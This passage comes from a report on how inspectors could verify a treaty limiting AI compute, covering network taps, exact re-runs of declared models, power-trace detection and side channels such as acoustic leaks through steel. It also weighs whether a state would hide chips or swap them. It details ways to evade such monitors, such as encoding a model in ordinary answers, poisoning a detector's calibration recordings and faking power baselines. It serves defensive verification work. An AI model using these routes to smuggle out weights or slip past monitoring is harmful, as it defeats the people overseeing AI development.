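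6. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the room and both sides receive it.

If the state can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the state may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides must investigate. If the clusters' results differ from each other, the two sides also investigate, and no result leaves the room.

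As with samples of chips, about 3,000 random checks would be enough even if only one record in 1,000 were false.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) aims to use taps at a data center's boundary to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, though the taps don't directly prevent the work itself. A state could train a forbidden model on declared chips, but would then have to get it past the taps, perhaps by encoding it in the wording of ordinary answers. Re-running the declared model limits this by showing which words it should have produced. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* makes the general point that the better a permitted computation predicts the output, the less hidden information the output can carry. If a site produced a million tokens (word fragments) a second and the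 re-runs left 0.01 bits of uncertainty about each, the state could smuggle out at most 10 kilobits a second.

Exact re-runs are difficult because the order of additions affects rounding. Cankaya says the state would have to record the chip model, the model's weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only this last number changes during normal operation. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using software not yet optimised for speed.

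Inspectors could check a training run by re-running short segments of it between saved copies of the model. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could submit code that appears to train a model but really loads finished weights hidden in the data. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the code as well as the result.

### Why an untrusted accelerator can do the re-run

Re-running a large model quickly takes powerful accelerators, and American inspectors may have no trusted chip that rounds numbers exactly as an Ascend does. Cankaya proposes letting them use an Ascend anyway, under the control of a small device they trust. The device gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the state's claimed answer, then compares that answer with the accelerator's result.

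Suppose the state claims that an approved model produced a certain list of 4,000 numbers, when the state actually ran a different model. A trojan in the Ascend could make the false claim pass by returning those numbers, but if the chip doesn't have them, the trojan has no practical way to reproduce all 4,000. The chip's output then won't match the state's list, whether the chip runs the approved model correctly or the trojan returns nonsense. The trojan could still cause a false alarm by returning nonsense when the state's claim is true.

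However, the state supplies the inputs and could hide the false numbers in them for a trojan to read. Inspectors could guard against this by repeating some checks on chips from another supplier. Baker and colleagues suggest having the state convert its code to run on the inspectors' hardware, though the results might then match only approximately. Inspectors could also simulate the state's chip on computers they trust, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated the overhead at about 10,000 times, so this would be practical only for tiny samples.

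### Measuring power at declared sites

Re-runs can confirm the work that a state declares. To find out whether the chips did anything else, inspectors can compare that work with the time the chips were running, which they can measure with electricity meters. Baker and colleagues propose the calculation

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

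Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 30 days, for a total of 720,000 chip-hours, and the state declares a training run of 10^24 operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run would take about 694,000 chip-hours, or 96 percent of the total. If the state's engineers could have reached 50 percent, the run would have needed only 556,000, leaving 23 percent of the chip-hours unexplained. Inspectors would have to decide whether the state was hiding work or just using its chips inefficiently.

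Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the energy used, but the energy per operation depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. Looking for patterns in the power draw is more promising, since power use rises and falls differently when a model is being trained than when it is answering questions.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The detection software was trained only on permitted work, which consisted of answering prompts and sitting idle. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways, such as alternating it with permitted work. Across a day of test recordings, it caught all 188 hidden training sessions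 that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds.

The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, because a large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips together.

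A state could also corrupt the recordings the software learns from. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. In a test where training ran alongside permitted work, the software then missed all the training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still caught undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips ran during those recordings.

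Kimpson did not test an opponent who adjusted the disguise to fool the detector. Kimpson also used an ordinary H200, whereas a state that designs its own accelerators could add circuits that smooth out their power draw.

### What the monitors would reveal about each form of substitution

| Form | Taps | Re-runs | Power meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Missing traffic, if enough chips are dummies | Nothing to re-run | Low power, unless it contains a heater |
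| Working replica | Less traffic than expected | Different rounding or lower speed | Possibly a different power pattern |
| Copied identity | Extra traffic, if the extra chip is on site | Nothing | Extra power, if the extra chip is on site |
| Altered chip | Traffic that conflicts with its records | Answers that don't match the declared work | Unexplained power or a training pattern |
| Understated performance | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Unexplained power, if inspectors know what declared work should use |

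A **dummy** produces no work, but one dummy in a group of 200 accelerators would reduce the group's output by only half a percent, which inspectors might not notice in the tap's records. The state could also declare the dummy idle. To find it, inspectors could fill the memory of every chip in the group with random data and ask for random pieces back. If the state kept a dummy's share of the data on another server, fetching a piece would take one or two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from local memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can detect this difference.

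A **working replica** does real work, but exact re-runs depend on the chip model. If the state declared a newer chip but ran the work on an older design, the last digits of its results would not match the re-run unless the replica imitated the newer chip's arithmetic.

Copying a chip's identity gains the state little against these monitors, because they don't rely on the chip's key. An extra chip in the declared hall would still need power and a network connection. The monitors would not detect a chip at a secret site, however.

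An altered chip can falsify its own usage record but not the tap's. If its record showed a million requests answered while the tap recorded data for two million, inspectors would know something was wrong. A training run that stayed within the group might produce no unusual traffic at the boundary until the state tried to remove the model, so power meters would be better for detecting it early.

**Understated performance** is the hardest to detect, because the state can do all the declared work correctly and use the spare capacity for hidden work. Suppose inspectors run a known workload and measure 350 watts at the chip's declared top speed. If the chip later averages 600 watts while producing the same declared output, the state has to explain the other 250. But the state could program the chip to waste 250 watts during the test, so that inspectors would measure 600 watts and hidden work would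 later fit within that total. To check for this, inspectors could compare the chip's efficiency with that of similar designs. Baker and colleagues also suggest measuring the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, which would show whether the state removed a speed limit after the test.

### Getting data past the taps

A state could also try to send data out by another route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the possibilities, including radio, sound, power cables and cooling water. In one experiment it cites, researchers used sound to send 17 megabits a second through 6 centimetres of steel. At that speed, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, could leave a data center in about nine hours.

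Inspectors could surround the servers with metal enclosures, filter the power cables and transmit radio noise. The maximum rate at which a channel can carry information is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies available and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to a kilobit a second, inspectors would have to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI expects that they could hold leaks to a few kilobits a second with parts costing less than 1 percent of the price of the cluster, but bases this on three weeks of research and not on a prototype.

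At 5 kilobits a second, leaking the 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years. Text is much smaller, so the same leak could carry about 25 million tokens a day if each token took 17 bits. This defence would be much better at keeping a stolen or secretly trained model inside than at preventing someone from using it.

### When the monitors are the target

Taps and meters contain chips too. If a state replaced a tap with one of its own, the new tap could send hashes of invented traffic, and the state could later supply matching data. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip when the adversary is highly capable. Inspectors would have the same problem with their own monitors if the state could access those monitors unobserved.

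A monitor can be much simpler than an accelerator. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, proposes limiting taps to collecting evidence and leaving the complex analysis to other computers. A tap that only computes hashes needs no software that someone could hack. The inspecting party could also make its taps in its own country, which it can't do with the inspected state's accelerators.

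An attack would be harder still if taps from several suppliers hashed the same traffic. Any disagreement between them would raise an alarm, so a state would have to replace or subvert all of them in the same way. Switching a tap off would leave an obvious gap in the record.

Physical guarding is the main defence against swaps, and Cankaya considers it essential for the foreseeable future. With 500 accelerators behind each tapped link, a site with 100,000 would have 200 links to guard. Inspectors could take away randomly chosen taps for examination, and could check the glass splitters with a microscope because these contain no circuits. Monitoring power would take more equipment. Baker and colleagues say precise measurements might require a sensor for every chip, while one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

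The inspected state also needs protection, because a tap made by its rival handles confidential data and could hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. Cankaya would have the state receive the hashes electronically and resend them with its own laser, which removes such signals. A splitter would send a copy of the resent hashes back to the inspecting party's tap to check that the state hadn't changed them.

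### Prototypes in late 2026

No one has published a test of the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a tap for a data center's boundary and estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. A tap would also have to remove messages hidden in the addressing and timing of network traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that does this, but it runs on a reprogrammed commercial switch. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need simpler, fixed circuits, which nobody has yet built for this purpose.

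Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing ways to tap the fast links between servers and has run early experiments on filling and checking memory. It also hosted the H200 that Kimpson used. Petrie and Aarne describe a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements, which falls well short of an Interlock with a secure enclosure.

Cryptography might eventually replace the isolated room. With a zero-knowledge proof, the state could prove that it had run a computation correctly, without revealing the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 A100s could check almost 11,000 requests a day, enough to detect cheating that affects just 0.03 percent of requests with 95 percent confidence. But these proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet made them reproduce an accelerator's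 rounding exactly.

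## Whether substitution is a likelier way to cheat than hiding chips

A state could also cheat by keeping real chips off the register from the start. Inspectors could then test every declared chip perfectly and find nothing wrong. A government choosing between substitution and hiding chips would consider how much it could gain from each method and how likely inspectors are to catch it.

### When cheating pays

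Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, treat verification as a game between an inspector and a party that may gain by breaking the rules. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected and L what it loses if inspectors catch it, both compared with complying. If the chance of discovery is P, cheating pays on average when

(1 − P) × G > P × L

or, rearranged, when P is less than G / (G + L). Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses this rule to argue that inspectors should aim higher when the state expects more from a secret model. If the gain equals the loss, a 50 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need 90 percent.

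Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses illustrative payoffs to model two countries that pause AI development. Each gets 2.5, in arbitrary units, if both comply. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes development. Cheating would gain it 0.7 or lose it 1.5, so a 32 percent chance of discovery would deter it. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that feared a catastrophe would want better odds, but in the same model a 95 percent chance of discovery takes almost eight times as much monitoring.

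Inspectors also have to detect cheating in time. In Gan's calibration, a country six months behind needs 12 months to overtake a rival that has paused. Two years into the pause, it needs less than six months because its stock of chips keeps growing. If inspectors came once a year, a state that started cheating just after a visit could overtake its rival before the next one.

### The risks of each route

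A state that swaps chips for decoys risks someone finding either the decoys or the secret site where the real chips run. A state that never declares the chips has no decoys to hide, but production or sales records might show that chips are missing. A state could instead alter the chips, which would not require a secret site.

| Route | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|
| Never declared | 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − s) |
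| Swapped for decoys | 1 − (1 − i) × (1 − s) |
| Altered in place | a |

Here r is the chance that records reveal the missing chips, s that someone finds the secret site, i that inspections expose the decoys, and a that imaging or outside monitoring exposes the alteration. The formulas treat the risks as independent.

Suppose records have a 20 percent chance of revealing the gap, the site has a 50 percent chance of being discovered, and inspections have a 95 percent chance of exposing decoys. Hiding chips would then fail 60 percent of the time, and swapping them for decoys would fail 97.5 percent of the time. A state that stood to gain three times as much from success as it would lose from being caught would accept any risk below 75 percent, so it would hide chips but not swap them.

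Substitution and hiding chips both need the same site, so s doesn't affect which is safer for the cheater. Substitution is safer only if inspectors are less likely to detect decoys than to discover from records that chips are missing.

### Finding a secret data center

Parshall calculates that a training run of 10^27 operations would take 20,000 H100s about two years, running nonstop with 8-bit arithmetic. With cooling, they would draw 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes, and take up at least 5,000 square metres. At the rate Parshall gives for Nvidia's more efficient liquid-cooled GB200 servers, the same computing power would still need about 19 megawatts.

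Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Their cooling equipment makes them recognizable. A 10-megawatt data center can fit in 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. At 1 megawatt it can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 kilowatts it fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test of software that classifies satellite images. The software found all the larger data centers in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, though intelligence agencies may do better.

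Those data centers were not disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state actively conceals a site, inspectors cannot rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger would be difficult to hide. A state could put the data center inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall estimates that about fifty US industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough power that an extra 32 megawatts would be at most a fifth of their load. China probably has more such sites because its industrial sector is larger. A state could also power the data center without the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

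*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that a state could power and cool 100,000 H100-equivalents hidden on the seabed, but would have great trouble repairing them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, for example by reseating a cable connector, and they can't do that inside a sealed underwater capsule.

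Natural variation in the sea's surface temperature would usually hide the heat from a running underwater site. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding the site during construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay the power cables it needs. Repair ships might also reveal the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to build underground or disguise a data center as an ordinary industrial building.

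A state could instead divide the chips among many small sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough. Parshall estimates how many random inspections US authorities would need to be 95 percent confident of finding at least one site within two years.

| Training run | Chips per site | Sites | Inspections a year |
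|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 2,048 | 12 | 77 |
| 10^27 operations | 16 | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 operations | 16 | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 operations | 16 | 13 | 24,112 |

These figures assume that each site shares an electricity meter with a business that uses at least five times as much power, and that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A 16-chip site with its own meter would be easier to find, because it draws 26 kilowatts day and night while most businesses use much less after closing.

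Utilities have found loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with customers' meter readings, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Parshall's method assumes inspectors can trust the meters. A government looking for a private company's secret chips usually can, but American inspectors in China would rely on a Chinese utility. If the state falsified the records of the host businesses, inspectors would not know which buildings to visit. They would need their own meters at substations and power plants and a way to account for private generators.

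The number of sites is also uncertain. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations would take 4,706 sites with 16 H100s each and cost $3.8 billion. Parshall revised Rahman's simulator, assumed internet connections ten times as fast, and got 298 sites with the same memory limit. Both estimates extrapolate from much smaller experiments.

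A secret project may be easier to detect through the people who know about it than through its buildings. Suppose each of those people has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 18 percent with 20 people and 87 percent with 200. In practice a state would choose loyal staff and watch them, which could lower these chances. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

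*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A US programme pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors would also need the right to follow up a tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request an inspection of any site at short notice, but no state has ever done so.

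### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The chips' locations are harder to establish than their owners. The large data centers Epoch has identified from public sources hold only 15 percent of the total. Governments could find many more from tax and customs records, but a state planning to cheat would control its own records.

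Smuggled chips are likely to be among the hardest to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases total nearly 300,000, about half of them from the Super Micro case.

To estimate the rest, the researchers had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. They used a range of 10 to 80 percent, with a middle value of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate calculation, based on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their sales, gave 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the smuggling cases. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both estimates use a few of the same cases.

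These chips escaped American export controls, but they aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Reselling them is legal in China, and dealers have advertised them online. If China left some of them out of its treaty declaration, foreign inspectors would have no sales records with which to prove the omission. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and might refuse to open military data centers to inspectors. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold.

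### Twenty thousand chips by three routes

Suppose a state has about a million accelerators, each equal to an H100, and wants 20,000 H100-equivalents for forbidden work.

A state that hides chips by never declaring them can use ones it already has. At the H100's 2025 price, 20,000 chips would be worth about $620 million, but that many would be only 3 percent of Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips. If nobody is watching its fabs, the state could use new chips. At Epoch's estimate for 2026, Huawei makes the equivalent of 20,000 H100s in about eight days. The state then needs a 32-megawatt site and a permanent repair crew, because a run on 20,000 chips would have nine or ten interruptions a day at the rate Meta reported.

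A country that swaps 20,000 chips for decoys needs the same site and crew as one that hides them, and it also has to build and install the decoys. In a stock of one million, 2 percent of the chips would then be fake. About 150 random checks that reliably expose a fake would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The decoys would also have to pass every later inspection. If inspectors checked 150 chips a year, the chance that they would find no decoys in three years would be about 1 in 8,000.

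If the state **alters all one million chips in place**, it needs only 2 percent of their time for forbidden work, which inspectors might not be able to distinguish from ordinary faults and delays. But it has to put the hidden circuit into the design before the chips are made and enrolled, and a million H100-equivalents is more than Huawei's total output for 2026. If the state altered only 100,000 chips, each would have to spend 20 percent of its time on forbidden work, which inspectors could detect much more easily.

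The state would also have to coordinate the forbidden work. It could run that work on the whole stock for 29 minutes a day, or full-time on 20,000 chips while the others did their declared work. Either way, any network taps between groups of chips would record the traffic.

| | Never declared | Swapped for decoys | Altered in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | Mostly the time to build the site | The same, plus time to make and install decoys | Probably years, for a new design and enough chips |
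| People involved | Builders, operators and repair crew | The same, plus those who make and install decoys | A few designers, plus those who run the forbidden work |
| Manufacturing | None, if the chips already exist | 20,000 decoys | Up to a million altered chips |
| Chance of discovery | Unknown; depends on records and the search for the site | At least 95 percent with 150 reliable checks | From almost none to almost certain, depending on imaging and outside monitoring |
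| Possible excuse | A company or the military acted without permission | A dishonest operator sold the real chips | The circuit is a mistake or a debugging feature |

The power figures are based on measurements of real servers, and the interruption rate is based on one documented training run. The 95 percent figure is a calculation that assumes a reliable test. Inspectors have such a test for dummy chips, but nobody has tried fingerprinting on a large stock of chips or against a state trying to defeat it.

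The entries on preparation time, people and excuses are judgements. No state has yet had the chance to cheat on an agreement of this kind, so nobody has measured how long a secret AI data center would go undetected.

### What would change a state's choice

At the start of an agreement, hiding chips is probably a likelier way to cheat than substituting them, because the chips already exist and the state does not need to deceive anyone who examines them. Nuclear history also suggests this. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors visited its declared sites. Baker's 2023 review, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, says that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but that weaker predecessors missed some serious violations. Any violations that were never discovered would be missing from this record.

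A thorough first declaration would make hiding chips less attractive. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that if the parties locate a very large share of existing chips at the outset, a cheating state will have few left to hide. If inspectors also monitored the fabs, a state that wanted chips for a secret site would have to take them from declared racks. So would a government that complied at first and changed its mind years later, because its existing chips would already be registered. Without monitoring at the fabs, it could secretly keep some of the new chips instead.

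Whether a state would substitute chips or hide them also depends on the treaty's compute limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10^24 operations. Rahman estimates that a cheat could finish a forbidden run at that limit within two years at two sites with 16 H100s each, using $1.6 million of hardware. A state has no reason to forge chips for a run that small. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a run needing 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts before cooling. That run would be much harder to hide, so a state that designs its own chips would have more reason to alter them in place.

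As algorithms improve, a dangerous model will probably need less computing power, which favours hiding chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At a factor of 3, work that takes 20,000 chips today would take about 2,200 in two years, and these would draw less than 4 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Rahman assumes that restrictions on research would slow the improvement to 50 percent a year, in which case the site's power draw would fall below 10 megawatts after about three years. Judging only what is technically possible, Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to become unworkable sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones. They do not predict what a government would choose.

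Substitution is more attractive when inspections are poor. If inspectors only read labels, as the Super Micro auditors apparently did, a state can put inexpensive decoys in place of chips with clean records and use the real chips elsewhere. If inspectors can't recognise an altered circuit and have no outside monitors, a state can alter its whole stock at little risk. But inspectors who doubt declared chips can respond in ways that are impossible with chips they haven't found. They can add monitors or, as Barnett suggests, have the state switch the chips off while they confirm that no power reaches them, though switching them off would be a heavy burden because the state would lose the chips' legitimate work.
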